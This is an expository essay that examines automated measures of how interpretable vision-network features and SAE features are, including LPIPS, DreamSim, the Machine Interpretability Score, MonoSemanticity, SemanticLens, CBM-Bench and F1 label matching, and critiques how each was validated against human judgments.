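Comparing two images pixel by pixel is a bad guide to how alike they look. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of the pixel values, but nobody notices. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead compares what an image network computes from each image. The distance between images *x* and *y* is

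$$d(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\mathbf{w}_l\odot(\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\,l}_{hw})\big\|^2$$

Here **x̂** and **ŷ** are the network's rescaled activations in layer *l* at position (*h*, *w*), and the layer has *H*ₗ × *W*ₗ positions. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so the weights **w**ₗ determine how much each kind of activation counts. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to people's choices between two distorted versions of a small image patch, so LPIPS mostly measures differences in blur, noise and texture.

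DreamSim compares whole images, using embeddings from several networks. For each NIGHTS triplet, training moved the variation people chose closer to the reference and the other farther away. Both measures can give a similarity for any pair of images, including pairs nobody has judged.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

The forced-choice feature test gives people nine strongly activating images (*E*⁺), nine weakly activating ones (*E*⁻) and two new images to choose between. To automate this, Zimmermann and colleagues compute the average DreamSim similarity *s*(*q*, *E*) between each new image *q* and each set of examples. They subtract one average from the other:

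$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-)$$

If *q*⁺ is the image that activates the unit and *q*⁻ is the other one, the probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks for the same unit.

Suppose *q*⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating images and 0.40 to the weakly activating ones, while *q*⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.20 and −0.10, so the number in square brackets is 0.30. The paper gives *α* as 0.16, but multiplying by 0.16 cannot produce a probability above about 0.65, and some units score 0.99. The researchers probably divided by 0.16 instead, which gives 0.87 in this example. They chose this constant using 5% of the units with human scores and fitted nothing else to those scores, so there was little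 risk of overfitting.

The weakly activating images count as much as the strongly activating ones. If *q*⁺ is equally similar to both sets but *q*⁻ closely resembles the weakly activating images, with a difference of −0.30, the probability is still 0.87. People can also take the shortcut of matching *q*⁻ to the weakly activating images, which is why they scored above chance in Colin and colleagues' control experiment. The MIS could therefore match human scores closely partly because the formula reproduces this shortcut.

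The MIS closely matches human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.80 across the units that people had tested in 2023, with about 30 answers per unit. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.82 for this correlation by treating each unit's human score as exact and simulating 30 new answers. This ceiling is slightly too high because the observed scores contain noise and so vary more than the true ones. Even with a ceiling of 0.82, the existing human data leave almost no room to show that another formula is better.

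The correlation across whole networks was 0.98, but this figure is much less informative. The version of the MIS that uses LPIPS also reached 0.98 across networks, although its correlation across units was only about 0.5. Averaging over about 85 units per network reduces independent errors about ninefold, so a measure that is poor for single units can still rank networks well. The comparison also had 14 data points for nine networks, because two of the networks appear in several versions of the task. People's scores varied far more between versions than between networks, so much of the 0.98 probably reflects the difficulty of the task rather than differences between networks.

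An earlier attempt shows how much the similarity measure matters for single units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had a program choose whichever new image was closest, by LPIPS, to any of the nine images that strongly activated a unit. They then compared its choices with people's for one network, ResNet-50. In the early layers the match reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was worse in later layers, so they limited the rest of their analysis to an early layer. Units in later layers often respond to kinds of object, and two photographs of the same kind of object may have little texture in common.

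The best evidence for the MIS is that it predicted how accurately people would judge units nobody had tested. Zimmermann and colleagues computed scores for such units in two networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and picked the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each. The high groups averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low groups averaged 0.63 and 0.59. They then recruited 236 people to take the test. People did best on the high groups, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on the low groups, and their accuracy was close to the predicted values. The correlation between score and accuracy across these units was 0.85, though choosing extreme units tends to raise a correlation.

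### From nine networks to 835

Zimmermann and colleagues used a formula they trusted to score more than 70 million units. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and better classifiers tended to score slightly lower (a correlation of about −0.5). They also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. Its average score was above chance before training, jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, and then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for things like colour, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score doesn't show that a unit does anything sophisticated.

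These findings assume that the formula works as well for the other 826 networks as for the nine with human data. Research on topic models gives some reason to doubt this. The usual automatic measure of a topic's quality is coherence, which rises when the topic's words often occur near each other in a large collection of text. One common version, for words *a* and *b*, is

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

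If two words each appear in 10% of passages and appear together in 5%, the result is 0.54. Words that appear together only as often as they would by chance get 0.

Researchers had checked coherence against people's judgments for older topic models, then used it to argue that newer neural ones were better. Hoyle and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, compared one classical model with two neural ones, using both coherence and human tests. One model was the clear winner on coherence, but not on people's ratings or their success at word intrusion. The coherence formula was unchanged, but the new models produced a different kind of topic. Image networks also differ from one another, and nobody has repeated the MIS validation on most of the types of network that MIS has been used to score.

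### Averaging the similarity of a feature's images

A simpler approach ignores the weakly activating images and measures how alike the activating ones are. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do this with their MonoSemanticity score. If *a*ₙ is how strongly image *n* activates the feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and **e**ₙ is the image's embedding in a separate network, the score is

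$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_na_m\cos(\mathbf{e}_n,\mathbf{e}_m)}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_na_m}$$

The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but only this version could produce the scores the paper reports. For example, three images might have activations of 1, 1 and 0.1, with a similarity of 0.9 between the first two and 0.1 for each of the other pairs. Their score is 0.77 because the weakly activating image has little influence.

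To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed online workers the 16 most activating images for each of two features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They did this for 1,000 pairs with 71 people, collected three answers per pair, and took the majority answer for each pair. It agreed with the score for 79% of pairs, but agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two features' scores were.

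| Difference in score | Majority agreed with the score |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 71% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 81% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 85% |
| Above 0.5 | 93–100% |

Pach and colleagues chose the pairs so that large differences were about as common as small ones, but large differences are rare in practice. The scores of SAE features in the last layer have a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, so two features picked at random would typically differ by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. For such pairs, the score is only moderately better than chance at predicting the workers' majority choice. Pach and colleagues do not report how often the three workers agreed, so some of the misses may be on pairs that also divided the workers.

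Their main finding is that SAE features score far higher than the network's own neurons, averaging 0.12 to 0.23 in the last layer compared with 0.0135. But the neurons' scores are strangely uniform, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. An ordinary neuron is moderately active on almost every image, so its score is close to the average similarity of two random images, regardless of what the images that activate it most strongly show. An SAE feature doesn't have this problem because it is inactive on most images. The gap therefore reflects sparsity at least as much as meaning. The workers couldn't have revealed this because they saw only the images with the strongest activations. Zimmermann and colleagues, whose score uses only the most extreme images, found no systematic difference between a layer's own units and two kinds of SAE. They studied different networks, so the results don't strictly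 conflict.

### Measures that beat the participants

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that their measures often did better than people. SemanticLens represents each neuron by the average embedding of the image regions that activate it most. A neuron counts as clear if those regions have similar embeddings, and as polysemantic (having several meanings) if the embeddings split into two groups with different averages. In studies with more than 218 online participants, the computed values correlated with people's judgments at over 0.74.

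Dreyer and colleagues showed people three groups of ten image regions, two from the same neuron and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 85.6% of the time, while a program that compared the groups' average embeddings was right more than 97% of the time. The researchers suggest that computed measures can be more reliable than people, but note that online workers often rush.

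The right answer in this task depends on which neuron the images came from. Suppose both neurons respond to dogs. A person may see three groups of dogs and guess, while the program separates them correctly by some slight difference in fur or background. If the purpose is to measure what people can understand, the program's result is wrong, because it counts the two neurons as easy to tell apart when people can't do it. People's own ratings of confidence and similarity were also better than the program's similarity values at identifying the trials on which people struggled.

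The correlations come from selected participants. For the odd-one-out study, Dreyer and colleagues dropped anyone with less than 55% accuracy, a reasonable way to remove people who were guessing. They also dropped anyone whose confidence tended to rise when they rated the outlier as more similar to the other groups. The two rules left 59 of 108 sets of answers. The second rule could easily raise the correlation between ratings and computed similarity, because it removes people whose ratings didn't follow the expected pattern.

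### Matching features between networks

Researchers also use automatic scores to decide whether features in two networks correspond. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues compared one such score with human judgments in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (June 2026). The score depends partly on whether a simple classifier built from features of one network still works with the matching features of the other. Eight volunteers, all colleagues or relatives of the researchers, completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, they saw images that activate a feature in one network, then chose which of two sets of images from the other network was more similar. One set came from the supposed match and the other from a random feature.

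They chose the match 66.5% of the time when the classifier transferred well and 58.6% when it transferred badly. For SAEs trained separately, whose features aren't expected to correspond, they chose it 51.7% of the time, close to chance. The difference between good and bad transfer remained after correcting for differences among people and among features, with an odds ratio of 1.50 (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81).

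So the score tracks something people can see, but not reliably. In a third of the trials with good transfer, people found the random feature's images more similar. Results also varied far more between features than between people. In the well-matched group, the reported spread implies that people chose correctly about 92% of the time for a feature one standard deviation above the average, and about 35% of the time for a feature one standard deviation below it. For features like the second, people consistently saw a likeness that the score didn't capture. The study compared only very good transfer (over 90% accuracy) with very bad (under 20%), and Dhimoila and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't validate every part of their benchmark.

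### Language models as judges

A language model can take a test designed for people, so researchers don't need a formula for similarity. On Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, one model's scores correlated strongly with people's, but that correlation doesn't show how the model finds the answer. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the study of a protein model, a simple rule based on residues (the amino acids that make up a protein) scored 0.363, about as well as the language-model judge, which scored 0.343. The judge's score therefore isn't evidence that it recognized anything about what the proteins do. Any study of this kind could easily check for this by running an equally simple rule on the same trials. For a text model, the rule could pick the passage whose highlighted words differ most in spelling from those in the other passages.

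The steps around an automatic judge can affect the score as much as the judge itself. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, examined one such procedure, Concept Polysemantic Entropy. It takes the 15 images that activate a feature most, masks everything except the relevant regions, and has a model describe each region in a few words. It then merges descriptions with the same meaning and computes the entropy, which is higher when the meanings are more varied. Suppose the model describes five regions as "zebra", five as "stripes" and five as "striped fur". The entropy is 0 if these are merged into one meaning and 1.58 bits, the maximum for three meanings, if they are kept separate. Alshami and colleagues also point out that the result depends on the cut-off used for masking, and that one phrase can cover things that look quite different.

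The proposed replacement, the Visual Polysemanticity Score, has no language step. It groups the embeddings of a feature's 15 regions into two to six clusters, and the feature counts as polysemantic if the clusters are clearly separate. Two SAE-based models were among the most polysemantic by the old score and among the least by the new one. In a study of human judgments, the new score correlated with the judgments at 0.513 and the old one at 0.175. The raters agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.698.

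The new score is clearly better, but 0.513 is not high. With that level of agreement between individual raters, a perfect measure should reach at least about 0.84. One likely weakness is that 15 unrelated regions don't form separate clusters either, so a meaningless feature can score as if it had a single meaning. Alshami and colleagues measure coherence separately, which should catch such features, and they found low coherence in every model of this type they tested.

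### Circularity

A measure fitted to human choices reflects how researchers collected those choices. The NIGHTS triplets were all unanimous, so DreamSim has no training examples of people dividing into groups, and its single score for each pair can't show such a split. It also learned from comparisons of whole images, whereas a feature may respond to one small region.

This doesn't make the tests of the MIS circular, because the people who tested the units did a different task from those who judged the NIGHTS triplets, and their scores could have contradicted the formula. It would be circular to use a DreamSim-based score to argue that human similarity judgments are the right standard for features, because we would expect the two to agree even if people's choices were a bad guide to what the features do.

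A milder version occurs when researchers choose a measure because it fits earlier human results. Alshami and colleagues preferred their new score partly because it agreed with user studies that the models' developers had reported, so that agreement is not separate evidence for the score or the studies. Their own study of people does provide separate evidence, because it compared both scores with new judgments.

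The network that supplies the similarities can also share blind spots with the network under test. Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2 to score CLIP's features, but repeated the analysis with a smaller CLIP network. SAE features still scored higher than ordinary neurons, but by less, and the average score for ordinary neurons rose from 0.01 with DINOv2 to 0.48 with CLIP. If two networks learned from similar photographs and both respond to the compression marks in image files, one could score the other's feature for those marks as highly coherent, even though people would probably see unrelated pictures.

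Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to score well on a measure like theirs. That would weaken the existing evidence for the measure, which comes from networks not trained that way. For example, a network could raise its score by having many units respond to plain colours. Researchers would need to test people again on the new networks.

### Human labels as another standard

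Klotz and colleagues rely on existing attribute labels instead of similarity judgments. They measure how well an SAE feature matches a label with the F₁ score,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of labeled images on which the feature fires, *FP* the number of unlabeled images on which it fires, and *FN* the number of labeled images it misses. An SAE often splits one concept between several features, so their method looks for a group of features that together fit the label. It starts with the best match, then repeatedly adds the feature that best covers the remaining labeled images, and stops when F₁ no longer improves.

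For example, suppose 100 images carry the label. One feature fires on 50 of them and nothing else, for an F₁ of 0.67. A second fires on 40 of the others and on 10 unlabeled images. Together they reach 0.90. Larger SAEs have more features to choose from, so they find better matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They report that theirs was the only measure they evaluated that reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

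Matching labels isn't enough, as the supervised models in CBM-Bench show. These networks learn to predict labeled attributes and then use them to classify the image. On CUB, a standard set of bird photographs, most of them predicted about 95% of the attributes correctly. But when researchers showed them synthetic birds with one attribute replaced, the networks detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time. They had apparently learned which attributes go with which species. Klotz and colleagues' paired images, which differ in one attribute, can expose this kind of failure. In their tests, larger SAEs tended to match labels better but respond less well to such changes.

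Labels also contain errors. CUB assigns many attributes to a whole species, so a bird can be labeled "striped belly" even in a photograph that hides its belly. A feature that correctly stays inactive for that photograph gets a lower score. Checking whether a network uses the labeled part is even harder. For one model on CUB, the share of the evidence that fell inside the correct region was 22%, 28% or 65%, depending on which method Alshami and colleagues used to draw the heatmap.

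Researchers can't use a list of labels to credit a feature for a concept that isn't on the list. For example, a feature that responds to bird feeders would match nothing on a list of bird attributes. Researchers would have to show people the images that activate it to find out that its meaning is obvious.
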